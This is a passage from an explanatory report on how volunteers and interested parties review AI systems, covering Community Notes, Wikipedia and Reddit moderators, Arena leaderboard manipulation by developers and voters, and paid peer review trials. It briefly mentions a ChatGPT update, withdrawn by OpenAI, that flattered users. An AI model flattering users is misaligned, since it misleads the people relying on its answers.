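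A fixed date helps gather a crowd, as the queue at DEF CON showed, but it leaves gaps between events. The flattering update was fully live for about three days before OpenAI began to withdraw it, so a yearly contest would almost certainly have missed it.

A visible response may encourage people to report again, but the evidence is limited. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes another medical scribe, Hyperscribe, whose users left 107 comments in about three months. The project team linked every comment to an investigation. In some cases they made a fix, and in others they asked the clinician for details or explained how the product worked. Most users of a feedback button get much less of a response, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether responding brought in more comments.

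People respond fastest to harm they feel directly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, posts on r/ChatGPT rose from the usual 125 a day to about 700. More than a quarter of that week's posts were complaints about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 30% of those complaints involved emotional support or attachment, though OpenAI's researchers had estimated that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social or emotional issues.

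These users may have learned from April that complaining worked, or they may have cared more this time. Either way, they were objecting to a model that experts considered safer. By mid-October, Altman had announced that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again, and users could choose a friendlier personality.

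## Why do people volunteer to review, and why do they stop?

The ChatGPT users who protested in August 2025 had lost something they valued. People who check AI answers for the public good usually have no such grievance, so organisers must appeal to other motives. Researchers have looked for those motives by asking volunteers and by watching what they do. Both methods have weaknesses, because people may give flattering reasons and the same action can have several explanations.

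### What volunteers say

Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer one another's questions for free. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2020) reports a survey of 70 of its users, who could give more than one reason for taking part. The most common reason was to increase their own knowledge, at 87.1%, while 68.6% wanted to contribute to the community, half wanted to raise their reputation score, and 24.2% wanted to earn badges. The respondents had clicked on an advertisement and got $10 each, so they may not be typical. Some may also have been embarrassed to admit that they cared about badges.

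The organisers of Galaxy Zoo asked volunteers on the project's forum why they took part and had received 826 replies by January 2009. But they titled the discussion "What Makes Galaxy Zoo Interesting?", which encourages people to mention interest, and forum readers were probably keener than the average volunteer. The team then interviewed selected volunteers for a study that *Galaxy Zoo* (2009) describes as more rigorous.

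Community Notes contributors are anonymous, which makes them hard to survey. For *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities* (2024), Yoon, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues needed six months to interview eight people who respond to misinformation in their spare time, because few replied to their messages. Five were X users, and the researchers asked them about a private discussion group that the company had set up for early contributors. One, a conservative, had joined so that no single ideology would dominate the notes. Another was competitive about scores and had ranked near the top for helpful ratings until X changed its metrics, and was inactive by the time of the interview.

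Belonging mattered too. Group members shared sources, drafted urgent notes together, and asked someone with a research background in natural disasters to help check claims about earthquakes.

Other contributors describe a motive closer to duty. Zach Lewis, a 21-year-old software engineer, joined Community Notes after misinformation led some of his friends to take hydroxychloroquine, an unproven treatment for COVID-19, according to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). The few heavy contributors who spoke to the news site Indicator mostly wanted to make the internet a slightly better place.

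### What their behaviour suggests

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites earlier research finding that Community Notes contributors tend to pick posts by their political opponents. This is slightly at odds with the wish to make the internet better, although a partisan may sincerely believe that the other side posts most of the falsehoods. Many PubPeer users also seem to want to catch wrongdoing, since most of their posts report misconduct.

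Public credit may matter less than expected. Research cited by Mohammadi and colleagues found that contributors posted more often and more neutrally after X stopped linking their notes to their profiles. Some may have been holding back for fear of harassment. But anonymous contributors can still enjoy a high score, so competitiveness could still motivate them.

An organiser can learn little from either kind of evidence about people who never volunteered. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026) did survey such people: more than 2,000 Wikipedia editors who qualified to be administrators but didn't hold the role. Administrators are trusted volunteers who can delete pages and block disruptive users. Interest in the role was low to begin with, and many of the editors surveyed knew little about it or found the requirements unclear. The selection process is also stressful,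 because candidates have to answer questions in public while other editors argue for or against them.

These obstacles explain why the number of administrators has been falling since 2018 on almost two-thirds of the most active Wikipedias. Administrators have been leaving at a normal rate, and those who remain are highly motivated, but too few people replace those who leave. A volunteer group can therefore shrink even if the work has not become unbearable.

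### How long note writers stay

Community Notes seems to have a retention problem. According to Indicator, 67% of people who wrote their first note in January 2024 wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025. One-year retention also fell. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 46% of writers who started in the first half of 2023 were still active a year later, compared with 40%, 34% and 31% of those who started in the next three half-years.

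These rates are not bad for a volunteer project. Most participants in the Zooniverse projects described earlier never came back after their first day. But Community Notes writers have already put in time as raters, so the rates probably leave out the least committed people, who quit before becoming writers. The decline may also have an innocent cause, since the most enthusiastic people tend to join early.

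So far, newcomers have roughly replaced those who left. By late 2024, about 40,000 people a month were writing notes, and 605,000 were active including raters. But much of the earlier growth came from opening the programme to new countries, and X has no more countries to add.

### Does it matter whether anyone sees the note?

Volunteers who write Community Notes on X have become less likely to see their notes published. *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025) describes the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas' analysis of 1.76 million notes. The share of English notes that X published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, and thousands of notes received no ratings.

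Part of the fall may be due to an apparent bot rather than human volunteers. This account, the most prolific contributor in English, submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, and X published only 3.1% of them. The publication rate for notes in Spanish rose from 3.6% to 7.1% over the same period.

Writers whose first note isn't published may leave because nobody sees it, or they may have written it carelessly and never intended to write another. To separate these explanations, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared new writers whose first notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold for publication with those whose notes scored just below it. Notes this close to the threshold should be about equally good, so a difference in how many of the writers return would probably be due to publication. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

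One complication is that scores change. A note with a final score of 0.37 may have appeared on X for a while before losing support, so the researchers had to allow for notes that had ever been visible:

$$\text{effect of publication} = \frac{\text{jump in the share of writers who write again}}{\text{jump in the share of notes that ever appeared}}$$

Both jumps are differences between the two sides of the threshold. If writers just above it were 5 percentage points more likely to write again than those just below, and their notes were 50 points more likely to have appeared, the effect of publication would be 10 points (5 divided by 0.5). The researchers left out notes within 0.01 of the threshold because X lets a published note's score fall to 0.39 before removing it.

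Indicator reported the first result in 2025, when publication seemed to make a new writer 5% more likely to write again. With data up to June 2026, the estimate is 9.6 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from −3.3 to +23.5, so the true effect could easily be zero. The study gives only weak support to the idea that unpublished writers leave because nobody sees their work. About 69% of writers whose first note fell just short of publication wrote another.

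The comparison also covers only first notes that came close to publication. It provides little evidence about people whose notes get almost no ratings, or who have written twenty notes without having one published. Either experience could be more discouraging than a near miss.

In May 2025, X accidentally stopped showing any notes for a short time, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual range. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues point out that those who kept contributing may not have realised that their notes were invisible.

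Yoon and colleagues' interviews suggest that any kind of feedback helps. The competitive note writer had made templates for common false claims but didn't know whether anyone used them. Another interviewee, who made videos for people with conspiracy theorists in their families, couldn't tell whether the videos had ever helped anyone talk to a relative, and relied on encouragement from other community members.

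### Did Grok draw volunteers away?

In March 2025, X users became able to check posts much faster by tagging Grok, the platform's chatbot, and asking whether a post was true. Indicator reports an estimate by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand that users had made almost 1.4 million such requests to Grok and another AI tool, Perplexity, by September.

Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou tested whether this hurt Community Notes. According to Indicator, they used data from the three months before Grok's introduction to project how participation would have developed without it, then compared the projection with the three months after. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection by statistically significant margins.

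Participation fell at about the time Grok arrived, but the study can't show that Grok was the cause. Everyone on X got Grok, so there was no comparable group without it, and three months is a short period for projecting a trend. The months before March 2025 included a change of US president, which may have made contributors unusually busy, and the months after March probably included the outage in May. Retention had also been falling well before Grok arrived. The totals don't show whether the people who stopped contributing were the ones asking Grok questions.

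Renault and colleagues also found that people proposed substantially fewer notes. They suspect that chatbots replace Community Notes more than they complement it, but say their data give no evidence of a causal effect.

*Asking Grok* (2026) reports limited overlap between the posts that Grok and the volunteers deal with. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check. Contributors had written no note on 84.4% of these posts, and only 3.3% had a visible note. Grok typically answered within a minute, whereas the median visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

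This evidence is consistent with Grok filling gaps, but Grok's answers could also create them. If a contributor reads an answer and decides that a note is no longer necessary, the post goes without one and counts as a gap.

People may leave a project for a chatbot or stay depending on what they want from the project. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) cites several studies in which the launch of ChatGPT reduced visits, users and questions on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. One of these studies found no such effect in similar communities on Reddit. Its researchers suggested that people go to Reddit partly to socialise, which a chatbot that answers programming questions cannot replace.

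### When AI writes the notes

AI programs have also taken over much of the writing on Community Notes. They wrote about 11% of visible notes in December 2025, and eight of them wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator. People are still needed. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that 41% of posts with a visible note had none by an AI writer. But when the AI writer it describes competed with others on the same post, it submitted its note first 60% of the time, so a person who has spent half an hour on a note may well find that a program has already submitted one.

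Raters might welcome the change because each rating was more likely to achieve something. About 29% of ratings on that program's notes went to notes that X eventually showed, compared with 17% for the top writers. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* estimates that AI notes required 304 ratings for every successful correction, compared with 908 for human notes. If volunteers care about results, AI writers may encourage raters while discouraging human writers. Nobody has yet shown that either group stays or leaves for this reason.

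### More work for moderators

Moderators on Reddit and editors on Wikipedia have to deal with AI-generated material. In summer 2023, Lloyd and colleagues interviewed 15 volunteer moderators of Reddit communities that restrict AI-generated content. One moderator from AskHistorians, where experts answer questions about history, said that people can paste in a chatbot's answer almost instantly, but a moderator has to read the whole answer to judge it. The moderators looked for repetitive wording, sudden changes in a person's style and factual mistakes. Most also used detection software, though they knew it was unreliable.

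Only three of the 15 said their workload had grown, and seven said AI material had become less common after their community made rules about it. The researchers had sought out communities that were worried about AI, so the problem may have been milder elsewhere. It may also have worsened since 2023, as AI writing has become harder to recognise.

Gilbert (2026), who studies online communities and moderates AskHistorians, gives a bleaker account in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*. Moderators there used to spend their time judging whether a writer knew the subject, and now they also have to judge whether the writer is a person. Users accuse one another of being AI, and once accused a famous historian. Moderators also sometimes mistake real people for AI and ban them, and some of those people then withdraw from the community. Gilbert calls the work "stressful,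 unsupported, and profoundly un-fun".

Wikipedia editors report similar experiences. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites research finding that language models made complex editing easier for contributors but gave other editors more to evaluate and verify. English Wikipedia now has an organised cleanup project and a rule allowing quick deletion of AI-written pages that nobody has reviewed. Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said that poor AI text from newcomers is quickly removed, while experienced editors often get praise for AI-assisted work. However, one experienced editor was "infuriated" by a false accusation.

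This is good evidence that AI adds unpleasant work, but not that it makes volunteers quit. Similar unpleasantness has driven volunteers away before, though. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues cite research on Facebook and Reddit in which volunteer moderators frequently left because of personal conflict, burnout and unsupportive leaders. Traumatic material is a major problem for paid moderators, but it was not the usual reason volunteers left. An AI oversight scheme might lose more people to arguments over verdicts than to disturbing chatbot answers.

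### How Zooniverse volunteers reacted to machine learning

About a third of Zooniverse projects now use machine learning, according to Zooniverse's *Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning in Public-Engaged Research* (2025), and volunteers have raised concerns about ownership, control, transparency and trust. Zooniverse then surveyed its entire email list before each of four workshops, and three of the surveys drew more than 1,000, 1,400 and 1,300 responses.

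Burgess and Blickhan (2026) report in *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* that volunteers' opinions of AI ranged from excitement to outright mistrust. The main worry was that AI would damage the quality of the data, though some volunteers also mentioned privacy and the environment. Most were wary of letting volunteers use AI to complete tasks, and very few had done so. Many wanted to choose whether to join a project that uses AI. Burgess and Blickhan caution that the surveys were meant to guide workshops and were not formal research on opinion. The surveys also don't show whether anybody left a project because of AI.

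These volunteers evidently care whether their work leads to good science. Someone who has classified thousands of galaxies to help astronomers may feel differently about the work after learning that a program could have done it, or that the classifications will mainly be used to train one. Organisers who want volunteers to check AI answers would do well to explain what a human adds and where the results go.

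### Would people do this for a profitable company?

Some people already help AI companies for free, such as the physicians who commented on Abridge's scribe and the voters on LMArena. But the voters got something in return, and the physicians were correcting their own notes anyway. Records of what they did can't show whether a vendor's profits discouraged others from helping, and there is almost no direct evidence on that question.

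The closest comparisons come from social media. *The Gray Area* (2026) cites an estimate that volunteers' moderation was worth at least $3.4 million a year to Reddit, or 2.8% of its 2019 revenue. Gilbert complains that moderators contribute to platforms' profits but get little support. Isabel Holmes of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online hate and misinformation, told CJR that moderation is work and that companies should pay for it. A Norwegian who used to write notes told CJR that he had left X because he disapproved of how it had changed.

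Commercial ownership doesn't deter everyone from volunteering, since 1.4 million people have written or rated at least one community note for X, a private company with a very divisive owner. But everyone on X can see a successful note, whereas a report about a chatbot's error usually goes to the developer, who may use it to improve a product without telling the person who sent it.

Volunteers who review out of duty would probably mind more than those who enjoy the puzzle if their reports went only to the company. An organiser could test this cheaply by inviting two random groups to do the same reviewing task, telling one that its reports will go only to the company and the other that its reports will also go into a public database.

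## What happens when reviewers have a stake in the result?

Some people need no persuading to review a company's product because they have a vested interest, meaning a financial, political or personal stake in how the review turns out. A rival would like to expose the product's faults, and the company's own staff would like a favourable verdict. Authors who post the only comment on their own preprints also have a vested interest, though a fairly harmless one. When few neutral people take part, people with a stake can easily make up a large share of the crowd.

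Suppose a chatbot's developer asks the public to vote on whether a disputed answer was harmful, and 30 coordinated accounts all vote that it was fine. Those accounts cast 23% of the votes if 100 neutral people also vote, but only 3% if 1,000 do.

Whether the group wins also depends on how divided everyone else is. If $n$ neutral people vote and a share $p$ of them already agree with the group, then $k$ coordinated accounts win the vote when

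$$pn + k > (1-p)n, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad k > n(1-2p)$$

If 40% of neutral voters agree with the group that the answer was fine, the group needs 21 accounts to win among 100 neutral voters and 201 to win among 1,000. At $10 an account, the cost of a false verdict rises from $210 to $2,010. But if neutral voters are split almost evenly, a small group can decide the vote even in a very large crowd. With 10,000 neutral voters, 49.9% of whom agree with the group, 21 accounts are enough.

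How much reviewers with a stake in the result can sway it depends on how many people judge that particular item. Community Notes has more than a million contributors, but if ten neutral people and three friends of the author rated a note, the friends would be 23% of its raters.

### Companies and partisans on Community Notes

For a time, the most active contributor to Community Notes was a business. Indicator traced the account to Web3 Antivirus, a cybersecurity startup that automatically wrote notes on posts promoting cryptocurrency scams. This is almost certainly the apparent bot that wrote tens of thousands of notes about such scams. The startup's founder, Alex Dulub, told Indicator that the company wanted to help users and make up for X's slow response to scams. A security company may also gain customers when people worry about scams, but readers could not take that into account because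 Community Notes gives its contributors pseudonyms.

Indicator concluded that the case was an example of X failing to deal with scams, although it had looked like somebody gaming the system. That seems fair, since other users' ratings still decided which notes appeared. But X published very few of the account's notes, so any time raters spent on the rest produced nothing the public could see.

The most prolific Spanish-language account concentrates on political misinformation in Venezuela, according to *Inside X's Community Notes*, a briefing by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas. This narrow focus suggests a political interest but doesn't prove one.

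Politics influenced what contributors did in the pilot, when the system was called Birdwatch. Allen, Martel and Rand studied the pilot in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) reports that Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a fellow Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a fellow Republican's.

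Contributors also favoured fact-checks written by members of their own party. Democrats rated 83.1% of fact-checks by fellow Democrats as helpful, compared with 43.3% of those by Republicans. Republicans rated 87.1% of fact-checks by fellow Republicans as helpful, compared with 25.9% of those by Democrats. A difference in quality can't explain this pattern, because if one party had written better fact-checks, both groups should have preferred them. The pilot's contributors were a select group, but the most active raters on Community Notes today also appear to be the most polarised.

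### Public consultations

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million, and the New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Arbel (2021) of the Associated Press.

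Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains that the coalition hired six companies to collect comments from the public by offering prizes such as gift cards. The companies instead made up comments and signed them with real consumers' names without their consent. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew this.

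According to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*, a single 19-year-old college student apparently submitted another 7.7 million comments. About four million comments seem to have been genuine, an enormous turnout for an open review, but the fakes still outnumbered them by more than four to one. High turnout therefore protects a crowd from being outnumbered only if fake identities are hard to create.

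European Union consultations on AI policy have drawn far fewer responses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of models such as GPT-4 can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The first consultation on the code received 427 submissions. The surveys on the first and second drafts received 354 and 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's summary, *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024), lists AI developers, other businesses, academics, civil society groups and rights holders among the respondents to the first consultation, but doesn't give each group's share.

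A related consultation, on the AI Act's definition of AI and its list of banned practices, gives a better idea of who responds. According to IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator, industry supplied 47.2% of nearly 400 replies and citizens supplied 5.74%. That is about 23 citizens in a union of some 450 million people.

These respondents were real, many knew the subject well, and they had good reason to spend days on a technical questionnaire. CEPIC (2024), a trade body for picture agencies, called the consultation on the code a crucial opportunity to represent its members' interests and said its detailed answers had earned it an invitation to a plenary session. Few members of the public have as strong a reason to reply, so an open consultation can overrepresent industry even if nobody cheats.

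### Who benefits from AI rankings

Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks chatbots by public vote and has much higher turnout. A high ranking brings a developer publicity and customers, and outsiders can bet on the rankings. DeFi Rate, a website that covers betting markets, describes contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket that pay out according to Arena's ranking on 31 December 2026.

Arena turns the votes into a score $s$ for each model. The difference between two scores corresponds to a prediction about how often one model beats the other:

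$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

A 17-point lead means that model A should win about 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Several rival models can easily fall within a gap that small, so a small error in a score can change a model's rank by several places.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the platform's testing rules let a few large developers take advantage of this. A developer could enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, see how each did, and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4, the researchers found 27 such versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

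Choosing the best of several scores tends to exaggerate a model's quality, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error, but a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from that error. The copies' margins of about 20 points either way imply a standard error of roughly 10 points. At that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. More votes shrink the error, and with it the gain. Arena estimates a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears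 as new votes come in after release.

Arena also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised a score by 100 points, because the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. This objection seems sound, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

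The two sides disagree less about who gets the data that voters produce. Arena said open models, which anyone can download, accounted for 40.9% of its matches, and accused its critics of reporting 8.8%. But in Singh and colleagues' published breakdown, models with downloadable weights account for 29.7% and fully open-source ones for another 8.9%, a total of 38.6%. They also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. Developers can use this data to improve their models, so volunteers' votes help some companies more than others.

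Arena denied giving anyone preferential treatment. It said that, under a policy published in March 2024, all developers could test as many versions as it had room for. Large labs test more models because they make more. But a policy formally open to everyone may still favour companies that know about it and have the resources to use it.

Singh and colleagues also had a stake, because several of them, including the lead researchers, worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking. They disclosed this and said they had started investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few matches. Arena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

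The criticism still had some effect. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a privately tested model's score is preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release, and Arena publishes a list of the models it has retired. But developers may continue to test several versions and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time.

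Voters can also distort a ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated from simulations that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change a model's position if the platform had no defences. Arena knew of no real attempts at the time, and worked with the researchers to strengthen its defences. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 votes and found that manipulating under 2% of them could raise some models by two or three places.

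A few honest votes can also have a large effect. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing just two votes, 0.003% of the total, replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top of the ranking. In both votes, someone had preferred a much smaller model's answer to that of the version in second place. The researchers had looked for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost never do this. But when the leading models are nearly tied, a small group can change which one is first, even if many people vote.

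### What interested reviewers are good for

A stake can also motivate reviewers to make the effort that neutral volunteers don't. In the earlier verifier's dilemma example, a careful check cost $2 but earned only 10 cents on average, because just one answer in a thousand was wrong. A competitor who would gain $5,000 of business by exposing an error can expect to gain an average of $5 per check, so they will keep looking. Someone the system has already harmed may need even less encouragement, because they already have the evidence.

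Martel made this argument about Birdwatch, calling partisanship "a good incentive for people to fact-check content". There is some evidence that partisans chose suitable targets. The researchers had professional fact-checkers review 57 of the tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading, and in 86% of cases at least one professional agreed. The sample is small and the test is lenient, since the other professionals may have disagreed. Still, contributors who mainly want to embarrass the other party can evidently find real falsehoods.

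This works because other people can check the claims. A rival's motive for reporting an AI medical scribe doesn't change whether the scribe got a medication schedule wrong. Similarly, any developer allowed to enter two identical copies of a model on Arena could repeat Singh and colleagues' experiment.

Motives do affect what people look for. A rival will report the scribe's errors and keep quiet about similar errors in its own product, so the number of reports is a poor measure of which product is safer. Rand suggested that the two parties on Birdwatch could in effect police each other, but this requires enough people from both to take part. Many faults in AI systems have no rival with a reason to report them. If every scribe on the market mishandles a rare disease, no vendor gains by pointing it out, and the few patients affected may never see their notes.

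False reports also take time to check. A company could overwhelm a competitor's safety team with plausible complaints, since somebody would have to read each one. An organiser can limit this by giving priority to people whose earlier reports proved correct, much as Community Notes makes newcomers earn the right to write notes.

Reviewers with a stake in the result are much less useful for judging and voting than for finding falsehoods. The Birdwatch contributors who found misleading tweets also approved most of their own side's fact-checks and rejected most of the other side's. Their partisanship helped them find falsehoods but did harm when they judged other people's work. When there is no fact to check, as when people vote on which of two answers is better, a biased vote counts as much as an honest one.

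Consultations fall somewhere in between. An official can check a picture agency's claim that a draft rule is unworkable, even though the agency wants payment for its members' pictures. But the official would learn very little by counting how many respondents made the same claim.

### Defences and what they cost in turnout

When reviewers disclose a stake, readers can take it into account. Singh and colleagues disclosed theirs, so readers knew to look carefully at claims that would help Cohere. On Community Notes, X requires AI programs that write notes to have their own accounts and carry a label. The label shows that a program wrote the note, but not necessarily who pays for it or why. Mantzarlis (2025) reports in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that by November 2025 an AI program called Zesty Walnut Grackle had become the most prolific contributor, with 1,143 notes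 since the start of September.

Disclosure rules can drive away many reviewers if they require real names. In the survey of machine learning researchers, requiring names would have excluded almost two-thirds of the people who were willing to comment publicly. An organiser could instead ask reviewers to state their interests, such as working for a competitor, and publish those without the names. This would be a small burden on honest reviewers, but it wouldn't stop dishonest ones from lying.

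Publishing the data barely reduces turnout and can catch some of the liars. Anybody can see which pseudonymous accounts write the most notes on X and what they write about. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, note that Meta and TikTok don't release comparable data about their versions of Community Notes. An account like the antivirus company's could dominate either program without outsiders noticing.

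Identity checks guard against invented participants. If the Federal Communications Commission had asked everyone named on a comment to confirm it, much of the fraud would probably have failed. *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that the European Commission allowed only eligible participants who had registered by 25 August 2024 to attend the opening meeting on its AI code. Nearly 1,000 people attended. Advance registration makes it harder to invent participants, but it also excludes anyone who hears about the code after the deadline.

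Such a check helps only if it keeps out a larger proportion of coordinated accounts than of neutral volunteers. Suppose it halves the neutral turnout from 100 people to 50. If it also cuts the coordinated accounts from 30 to 3, their share falls from 23% to 6%. If all 30 get through, their share rises to 38%, which makes capture easier. Even a perfect check would not exclude real participants with a stake in the result, such as the companies that answered the EU's consultations.

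A bridging algorithm is designed for biased raters and requires agreement between opposing camps. Thirty accounts from one political camp can't publish a note by themselves, even if few other people turn up. But because the algorithm needs raters from both camps, low turnout becomes a bigger problem. De la Fuente and colleagues found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished, while roughly half of the published notes were about lighter subjects such as culture and lifestyle. Of the widely shared false claims they examined about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10% got a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

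This may discourage volunteers. The number of active contributors has been roughly flat for two years. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute this to weak incentives, since many notes get few ratings and contributors rarely see their work make a difference. They suggest rewarding consistent, high-quality work with statistics and contributor levels.

Bridging also protects only against divisions the software can detect. On Community Notes, the scale of viewpoints that the software infers mostly reflects politics. A chatbot company probably employs people on both the left and the right. If they all approved a note defending their employer, the software could count their approval as broad agreement, even though they share a financial interest.

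Rivals and injured users are most useful when they search for faults, and people with no stake are most useful when they decide which reports are right. Community Notes separates these jobs by having human raters judge the notes that AI programs write. According to the R Street Institute, raters' most common criticism of AI notes was that they were unnecessary. That criticism is a useful check on programs that can write at almost no cost. The EU also had independent experts draft its code while companies and other groups commented, although the experts held additional workshops just for AI developers.

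The drawback is that neutral people are hardest to find for the job of deciding, because they gain nothing from a particular verdict and have to read whatever the interested parties send. Even the relatively efficient AI notes needed about 300 ratings for each published correction. If only ten neutral people agree to rule on complaints about a chatbot, and three allies of its developer join the panel, those allies will have 23% of the votes.

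## Do payment and recognition bring more and better reviewers?

An organiser who is short of neutral reviewers can offer to pay them. Academic journals are a good place to test whether this works, because referees normally review papers unpaid and a journal can easily offer money to only some of them.

### Three journals that paid their referees

In a trial published in 2014, the economists Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor randomly divided 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. The control group had six weeks to submit a report. A second group had four weeks, and a third had four weeks and an offer of $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told referees in the fourth group that it would publish how long each of them took.

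The journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered more money in a simpler design. From September 2023 to March 2024, it sent 715 invitations to review, alternating between two-week periods when every invitation offered $250 and two-week periods when none did (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*).

*Biology Open* went furthest, by putting paid reviewers under contract in advance. They earn £220 per manuscript, but only if they submit a good review on time, according to *Biology Open 2025* by the journal's editor-in-chief, Gorelick (2026). After a small pilot in 2024, this became the journal's default in 2025. The comparison with unpaid review isn't randomized, because some manuscripts went to unpaid reviewers when no contracted reviewer had the right expertise. The journal's figures in the table come from Research Information's *Biology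 Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*.

| Journal and payment | Invitations accepted, paid against unpaid | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Public Economics*, $100 | Little or no difference | Median of 28 days against 36, with the same deadline | Little or no difference |
| *Critical Care Medicine*, $250 | 53% against 48% (not statistically significant) | Median of 11 days against 12 | Median score of 75 out of 100 in both groups |
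| *Biology Open*, £220 | 67% against 23% | Average of 5.5 working days to a first decision, against 37.7 | Fewer low-scoring reviews |

In the first two trials, payment made little difference to whether referees accepted invitations. At *Critical Care Medicine*, it did help those who accepted to finish, with about 94% of them submitting a review when paid, compared with 88% when unpaid. The share of invitations that produced a review rose from 42% to 50%. *Biology Open*'s gain in acceptance is much larger, but its paid reviewers had already agreed in principle to do the work when they signed their contracts.

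A shorter deadline sped up reviews more than money did at the *Journal of Public Economics*. Cutting the time allowed from six weeks to four reduced the median review time from 48 days to 36 and cost nothing. A $100 payment took off another eight days. Publishing referees' review times saved only about two and a half days, but it worked best on tenured professors, who responded less to cash and deadlines. *Biology Open* combined payment with a tight deadline and a ready pool of reviewers, so it's unclear how much of its improvement came from the money.

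None of the trials gives much reason to think that payment makes reviews better or worse. The evidence from *Biology Open* is the weakest on this point. Editors in its pilot rated each review on a three-level scale (Gorelick and Clark, *Fast & Fair peer review*, 2025), but they apparently knew which reviews the journal had paid for, according to a published critique.

### What an extra review costs

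Offering $250 for every review would cost *Critical Care Medicine* nearly $150,000 a year, according to the trial's conference abstract, *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*. Most of that money would go to people who would have written a review anyway. If each review earns $w$, and payment raises the share of invitations that produce a review from $r_0$ to $r_1$, then

$$\text{cost per extra review} = \frac{w\,r_1}{r_1 - r_0}$$

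*Critical Care Medicine* paid $51,500 for 206 reviews. Without payment, the same invitations would have produced about 175, so each of the roughly 31 extra reviews cost about $1,640.

Payment is more cost-effective when hardly anyone would have helped for free. Physicians commented on about 1% of the notes drafted by the AI medical scribe described earlier. If paying $5 a comment raised that to 3%, two-thirds of the paid comments would be new, and each new one would cost $7.50. It's unclear whether $5 would have that effect. The journal trials don't show how many people would respond to a paid open call, because the editors approached suitable experts individually.

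Reviewers' fees are also only part of the expense. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) puts the cost of the *Biology Open* pilot at £50,000 to £60,000, of which reviewers received £16,820. Most of the rest went on staff and systems, and legal fees for the contracts came to £5,815. Much of this was a one-off expense, but an organiser who wants to pay volunteers $5 a report should also expect to spend a good deal on administering the payments.

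### When payment drives volunteers away

Offering money can also reduce people's willingness to help for free, an effect called crowding out. The sociologist Richard Titmuss made the classic argument in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). He compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many were paid. He argued that a market in blood discouraged people from giving and made the supply less safe. But the two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of payment.

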